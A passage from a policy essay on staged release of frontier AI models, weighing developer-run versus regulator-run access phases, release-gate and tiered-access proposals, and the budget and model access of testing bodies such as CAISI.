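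### Developers or regulators

Developers have better information than a regulator is likely to get. They can see requests as they arrive and change a safeguard the same day. Microsoft capped the length of Bing conversations three days after Roose's chat, when a regulator would probably not yet have had the records. But developers also gain from opening access early, and it was up to them to interpret almost every trigger in the table. In comments published by the think tank CNAS (2026) on the June order, Vivek Chilukuri argued that a voluntary scheme leaves security to "the judgment and goodwill of a few companies". Chilukuri thought such a scheme could work for a time but was untenable in the long run.

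A regulator does not earn money from a release, and it can apply the same rules to every company in its jurisdiction, which a careful developer cannot. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that if one developer releases a model without restrictions, people with bad intentions can use it instead of an equally capable restricted one. A common rule would reduce the pressure on developers to open access before their competitors.

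However, the rule does not apply abroad. If a foreign developer publishes the weights of a comparable model four months into a six-month phase, the phase keeps the model from defenders for two more months while attackers have one just as good. The useful length of a phase therefore depends on how far the model is ahead of its rivals, which regulators and developers can only estimate. A phase meant to find faults in the model itself may still be worthwhile after a rival appears, because the model's own customers would encounter those faults.

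Delay has drawbacks even without rivals. OpenAI made this objection to the GPT-5.6 preview on behalf of users and defenders. The drug safety paper cites a similar warning that excessive caution, or repeated demands for more data, can reduce the health benefits of new medicines. A regulator may wait too long because people tend to blame it for harms it allowed, while few notice the benefits it postponed.

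A government can coordinate the finding and fixing of software flaws better than a developer running a preview alone. The June order directed agencies to create a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and prioritize repairs. The Mythos preview had found flaws faster than people repaired them, and Anthropic could choose who received the model but had little control over repairs. More money and staff for repairs might therefore protect more people than a longer preview would.

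Favouritism is harder to prevent, because early access to a powerful model is valuable. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu notes that the June order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Developers also choose partners without published criteria, but a company that loses out to a competitor can take its business to another developer, an option it doesn't have when the government chooses.

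### Proposals for gates and tiers

Liu would leave the final decision with the agencies but add outside assessments by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those partners do. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take extra time and resources. Some extra time seems worth accepting for the threshold decision, because it determines whether a model goes through the process at all. The proposal does less to address the end of the partner phase, for which the order sets no condition.

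*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stronger system that it calls release gate regulation. Companies would first share their own safety tests, and independent bodies would later run their own. In time, regulators could decide whether to authorise a high-risk model's release. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe with its safeguards, the regulator could order more tests, more safeguards or further training. It could also have testers examine a model during training, which would reduce the delay at the end.

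This lets the regulator approve or refuse, an option the voluntary American process lacks. Someone would still have to define "acceptably safe". The arithmetic above can turn a tolerable rate of harm into a number of tests, but it can't determine what rate people should tolerate. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that in Europe this partly moral judgement should not be left to a company's engineers or managers and should reflect what society finds acceptable.

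Toh and Jain would have regulating bodies assign each AI system to one of three permanent tiers:

1. systems for learning, which anyone could use and which might have open weights
2. systems for research and development, with identity checks that become stricter as capability rises
3. frontier systems, available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes

A system's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. If these indicated different tiers, the highest would apply. A system not yet shown to be safe would get the narrowest access within its tier, or move up a tier, until its developer supplied evidence of its safety. This would work much like a phase with a stated exit condition.

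Taken literally, the scheme would remove the public's access to many of the best current models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are frontier systems by capability, which puts them in the third tier. A good safety record can widen access within that tier but can't move a system out of it. Anthropic's split of one model into Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users doesn't clearly fit the scheme. The tiers would also need frequent revision, since a frontier model can become ordinary within a year.

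Toh and Jain compare three options for who should assign the tiers. Developers are fast, but nobody independently verifies their decisions. Regulators that set thresholds in law have authority, but they are slow and their thresholds are crude. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, which would work from published evidence. That seems the best of the three if the body has enough staff and the legal right to access the models.

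### Whether the testers have the capacity

In the United States, the obvious candidate to run such phases is CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it has a small budget and unstable leadership. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted days and the next a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs it temporarily. It has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

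Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings for political reasons or to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, and a larger budget would not make the centre's conclusions more independent.

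OpenAI spent 700,000 chip-hours looking for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 per chip-hour. That is a tenth of CAISI's annual budget, for one kind of test on one family of models. CAISI doesn't need to repeat everything a developer does. It can also ask the developer for computing power, which Anthropic has promised to provide, but it would then depend on the company it is checking.

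Money alone would not solve the problem of access. The British institute has a much larger budget, but Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports in September that it would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute published results for two of OpenAI's newest models in December, so the refusal was neither complete nor permanent. Still, a tester that relies on invitations cannot be sure of seeing the most important model, or of seeing it before release.

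For now, the most workable arrangement is probably for developers to run the phases and for a regulator to set the exit conditions, check a random sample of the records and commission independent attacks. The regulator would need fewer staff than if it ran every preview itself, but more than CAISI seems to have. It would also need a legal right to access the model and the records.

The regulator would also need a deadline, and a rule for what happens if it misses it. If missing the deadline makes the model available to everyone, a company can benefit from an understaffed regulator. If the model stays restricted, officials can block a release by doing nothing. A better default would be to let the developer expand to about ten times as many users, while keeping the safeguards and the power to withdraw the model. Developers would not have to wait indefinitely, and the regulator would get more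 evidence before deciding whether to allow access for everyone else.
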